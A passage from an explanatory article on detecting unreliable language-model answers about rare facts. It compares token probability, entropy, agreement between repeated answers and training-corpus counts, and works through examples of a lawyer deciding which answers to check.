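Even for birthdays, a model could avoid the limit by giving the dates it has learned and saying "I don't know" for everyone else. It would make no errors, but it would no longer be calibrated in the sense of the theorem, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. In the example, $\delta$ would rise to about 0.20 and cancel out the share of singletons. Looking up the date would also avoid the limit, since the model would no longer depend on what it had learned in training.

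Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess can only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

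$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50 per cent the penalty is 1 point, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience. At 90 per cent it is 9 points.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of models. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 points and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.1 falls behind, 46 to 54. With a penalty of 9, it would score about −130 and Gemini 4 Carbon about +18, although both models might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated the penalty. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point. A lawyer who would lose more from a false citation than from looking one up should therefore prefer the model that answers fewer questions.

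## Which signals warn that an answer about a rare fact is unreliable?

Choosing a cautious model lowers the overall error rate, but a lawyer still has to decide which of its answers to check. If a model dates *Davies v. Mann* to 1842, possible warning signs are that it gave the date a low token probability, that it gives different dates when asked again, and that few documents mention the case. Checking some of these signs requires data that only the model's developer has, and each of them misses some errors.

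### Six signals on the same answers

Ni and colleagues tested most of the candidate signals on the same questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They used half of the answers to choose a cut-off for each signal, then measured how often that cut-off correctly classified the other half as right or wrong. To measure agreement, they drew ten more answers per question (three for ChatGPT) and had another model judge whether the answers matched.

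| Signal | Films | Songs | Players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 82% | 81% | 69% | 77% |
| Agreement between answers | 79% | 84% | 67% | 77% |
| Stated confidence | 65% | 66% | 58% | 63% |
| Popularity of the subject | 70% | 68% | 55% | 65% |
| Popularity of the answer | 68% | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| Articles mentioning both | 88% | 87% | 62% | 79% |

Stated confidence and the two popularity measures add little to always guessing the more common outcome, which would score roughly 50 to 65 per cent. Agreement sorted the answers no better than token probability did, although it requires ten more answers. But its raw scores are less misleading, since wrong answers averaged 0.32 for agreement and 0.77 for token probability.

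Counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer worked best for films and songs. Its score fell to 62 per cent for players, which of the three sets is the most like rare facts.

### Entropy and the edge of a model's knowledge

Entropy can distinguish between answers with the same token probability. For example, when a model gives a year a probability of 0.5, the remaining probability may fall on one alternative or be spread across 50.

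Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, used entropy to look for the limits of what small models know. A larger model wrote the questions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for questions that changed the entropy of the smaller model's answers. Wang and Lu classed an answer as within the smaller model's knowledge if its entropy was 40 or less, and beyond it if its entropy was 170 or more. Only about 20 per cent of more than 2,000 answers fell between these thresholds.

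They also tested entropy on three sets of questions, some of which have no known answer. On one set, entropy identified 78 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 61 per cent of the answerable ones, an average of 70. The model's own ratings of how sure it was identified 16 per cent of the unanswerable questions and 96 per cent of the answerable ones, an average of 56. Entropy had the highest average on all three sets.

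These results are weak evidence about rare facts. The questions that Wang and Lu's method classified as beyond the models' knowledge include "Are there limits to human creativity?", which has many reasonable answers and no correct one. Answer length probably also affects the entropy scores. Under the paper's formula, the entropy of one token choice can't exceed about 11.5 (16.6 in bits) for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The published examples range from 26 to 211, so they must be sums over many tokens. A long essay on creativity will therefore score higher than the name of a treaty, regardless of the model's knowledge.

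A low score doesn't show that an answer is right either. One question classed as within the models' knowledge was which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War", but there were several such wars, which ended with different treaties. A fairer test for rare facts would use questions with answers of similar length, such as the years of well-known and obscure cases.

### Agreement between repeated answers

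Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a model gives the year of *Davies v. Mann* ten times. Six answers amount to 1842, whether the model writes "1842" or "the case dates from 1842", two to 1840 and two to 1852. The semantic entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

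Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested whether semantic entropy and other signals from one model tracked the share of other models that got a problem wrong, using two sets of 500 mathematics problems. Semantic entropy correlated with that share at 0.51 on both sets, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for average token entropy. Disagreement between answers to reworded versions of a problem correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.56 and 0.53.

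Agreement between repeated answers may have more of an advantage over token-level measures when answers are long, because routine tokens dilute the average in a mathematics solution or a legal explanation. Ni and colleagues' models answered with a short name, so this dilution was less of a problem there. A user could ask a model to explain the last clear chance doctrine ten times and compare only the year, the court and the winning party.

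Agreement among a model's answers to rewordings of a question can mislead in either direction in a single case. Qwen3-8B got an easy algebra problem wrong but answered all seven rewordings of it correctly. Because those seven answers agreed, only comparing them with the original answer would have exposed the mistake. On a harder problem, the model's original answer was right, but it gave that answer to only two of the seven rewordings and gave the same wrong answer to three others.

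Repeating the question also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, such as confusing last clear chance with contributory negligence, because the semantic entropy would be zero.

### Phrase counts in the training text

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, measured how much counts from the training text help detect hallucinations when added to token probabilities. They used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' public training text in a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow it so that software can count any phrase quickly.

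For each question, the researchers counted all sequences of one to five tokens (n-grams) and the key phrases that GPT-4o picked out. For each answer, they counted single tokens, pairs of tokens and the whole answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which supply no source text, and from CoQA, which gives the model a passage containing the answer.

The counts alone were weak signals. The frequency of a question's wording predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 (0.5 is chance) on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and had no measurable relation to correctness on CoQA. Very common answers were often wrong because they tended to be stock phrases. Among less common answers, those with higher counts were more likely to be correct.

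Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table shows the best accuracy in their main results for the larger model.

| Questions | Log-probability only | With n-gram and phrase counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are small enough to be due to chance. The gain on NQ-Open is large but uncertain, since the published accuracies are consistent with test sets of only 33 answers. It is probably real, though, because the improvement was similar, from 52 to 65 per cent, under a looser rule for marking answers correct.

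At least some of the wrong answers that two-token scores help identify have nothing to do with knowledge, though. One classifier isolated 57 wrong answers in a narrow range of these scores, and in the published examples the model had just written "Q:", copying the format of the prompt. Any reader would notice such errors without an index of the training text.

A more basic weakness of phrase counts is that even a huge collection of text often lacks ordinary wording. In the NQ-Open questions, 21 per cent of four-token sequences and 44 per cent of five-token sequences never appear in the indexed text. A missing exact phrase is therefore weak evidence that a model has had no chance to learn the fact.

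### Counting names that appear together

Names vary less in wording than phrases do, so *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracts each claim in a sentence as a subject, a relation and an object, then counts how often the subject and object appear within 1,000 tokens of each other in the 4 trillion tokons used to train OLMo 2. If the count is zero, the system searches Wikipedia and rewrites the sentence.

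In one example, OLMo 2 named Anna Żuławski as the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the training text, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found the right person, Małgorzata Braunek.

Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets to see what this check misses. The check had flagged 95 of 183 false sentences in one set and 95 of 202 in the other, or about half. In roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the misses, the two names appeared together but the stated relation was wrong. An explanation that reverses the doctrine of last clear chance would also pass, because the doctrine, the case and the word "plaintiff" do appear together.

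A stricter version also requires the exact phrase made of subject, relation and object to appear somewhere. It caught about 80 per cent of the false sentences and raised the share of correct final answers by about 2 percentage points, but it needed 39 to 51 per cent more searches. Min and colleagues sampled only wrong answers, so they did not measure how many true sentences either check flags. The stricter one probably flags a great many, given how often Zhang and colleagues found ordinary phrases missing.

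Aliases such as "NYC" and "New York City" also cause false alarms. The index can't cover events after its text was collected. Running it locally takes about 28 terabytes of disk space but no specialised processors, and a public service offers the same counts.

### Letting rarity trigger a search

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed a simpler rule of searching only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fall below a cut-off. This rule needs no access to the model or its training text. But page views measure only how popular the subject is, so an obscure detail about a famous subject would not trigger a search.

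QuCo-RAG applies a similar rule before the model starts writing, searching if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in the training text. FLARE, an earlier method, searches when token probability is low. The table below shows the share of exactly correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 1,000 questions that require combining several facts.

| Average mentions | Questions | No search | One search first | FLARE | QuCo-RAG |
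|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 13% | 14% | 11% | 23% |
| 1 to 50 | 236 | 12% | 23% | 16% | 28% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 335 | 25% | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 25% | 29% | 30% | 42% |

Without a search, accuracy doubles once the names appear more than 50 times in the corpus, then stays level. Corpus frequency can therefore separate very obscure subjects from the rest, but it doesn't give a finer ranking. Raising the cut-off from a thousand mentions to ten million hardly changed overall accuracy, which stayed between 32.2 and 32.7 per cent.

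Unhelpful searches could also explain FLARE's poor results on rare names, which Min and colleagues take as a sign that models don't register their own uncertainty about those names. FLARE searched about once per question in the rarest group, but its searches didn't help. Its search terms can include the model's mistake, as when it looked up a director whom the model had wrongly named. Another method searched after every sentence and still got only 14 per cent of the rarest questions right. Much of QuCo-RAG's advantage may therefore come from using better search terms and rewriting the sentence, rather than from choosing better when to search.

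### Signals for users of closed models

Researchers cannot count directly in a model's training corpus when the company keeps it private. Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's training text as a substitute, assuming that large training collections overlap. With it, GPT-5-chat's accuracy on the same kind of question rose from 50 to 60 per cent, while a single search at the start gave 51 per cent.

Token probabilities may also be unavailable. Min and colleagues ran FLARE on GPT-4.1 but couldn't run it on GPT-5-chat because of limits on OpenAI's interface. Users can't apply methods that read a model's internal numbers if its weights are private. The remaining signals are stated confidence, repeated answers, public popularity and output frequency, which require only the model's text or public data.

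Output frequency takes little compute to collect. The 8,192 lists that Hong and You drew total at most 131,072 tokens. However, it can warn only about names. A list of doctrines gives a count for "last clear chance" but not for a date such as 1842. The frequency below which an answer is flagged as unreliable would also depend on the length of the lists. When Hong and You allowed 32 tokens per list instead of 16, the uncompressed Llama named roughly twice as many legal concepts.

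Neither Hong and You nor the studies of repeated references by Naser and others tested whether a model gives more accurate explanations of the concepts it lists more often. A direct test would have lawyers grade explanations of common and rare concepts without knowing how often the model lists each one. AUROC would then measure how well output frequency separates good explanations from bad ones, and whether adding it to token probability improves that separation.

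### A worked decision

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers about rare facts are wrong, and that a warning flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 30 per cent of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Wrong | Correct | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 180 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 420 | 16% |

The warning's usefulness depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose looking up an answer takes 10 minutes and always reveals an error, and an undetected error adds 30 minutes of later work. Checking a flagged answer then saves 19 minutes of later work on average, while checking an unflagged one saves about 5, so only the flagged answers are worth checking.

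If a false date goes into a court filing and the error wastes five hours, even an unflagged answer carries an expected loss of 48 minutes. The lawyer should therefore check every answer, whether or not it is flagged. The warning changes the decision only if a lookup takes between 16 and 64 per cent of the time an error wastes.

The share of wrong answers matters just as much. With the same warning:

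| Wrong answers overall | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% |
| 40% | 64% | 16% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

Most warnings on familiar subjects are false alarms, while more than half of the answers without a warning on very obscure subjects are wrong. The bottom row is plausible, since the open models that Ni and colleagues tested got at least 87 per cent of the players' birthplaces wrong. It may be too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that the warning works as well on obscure subjects as on familiar ones, and every signal in Ni and colleagues' results was weaker for players than for films.

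### What declining and searching leave unsolved

If the model in the example declines to answer whenever the warning appears, the user loses 180 correct answers. Of the 500 answers that remain, 80 (16 per cent) are wrong. These errors, which the warning missed, probably include confident ones based on a strong but misleading association.

A search can replace a wrong answer instead of just removing it. Suppose it corrects three-quarters of the flagged errors and makes 5 per cent of the flagged correct answers wrong. The model then answers all 1,000 questions and gets 169 wrong: 80 that were never flagged, 80 that the search failed to correct and 9 that it made wrong. The error rate falls from 40 to 17 per cent.

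Searches sometimes make answers worse. When Min and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the results of one search before it answered, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 29.5 to 12.9 per cent. Some of that drop is probably due to format, because a score that credits partial matches fell less, from 37.7 to 29.2. These are small or older models, and newer ones are likely to use search results better.

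A third option, passing flagged questions to a stronger model, has a similar limit. On the second-hardest group of problems in Bao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 got 69 per cent right, while two smaller models averaged 23 per cent. On the hardest group, GPT-5.4 got only 33 per cent right.

Searching helps least when there is little to find. If searching corrected only a quarter of the flagged errors in the example because the sources were poor, 33 per cent of all answers would still be wrong. A search for a village court's filing deadline might find nothing, the rules of a neighbouring court, or several pages that copied the same outdated notice. In the last case, the sources would agree with one another, and so would repeated answers based on them.

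Corpus counts can't settle such a question either. A real deadline that nobody has written about online and an invented one both have a count of zero. If the only reliable record is in the clerk's office, the model should say that it found no source and suggest asking the clerk.
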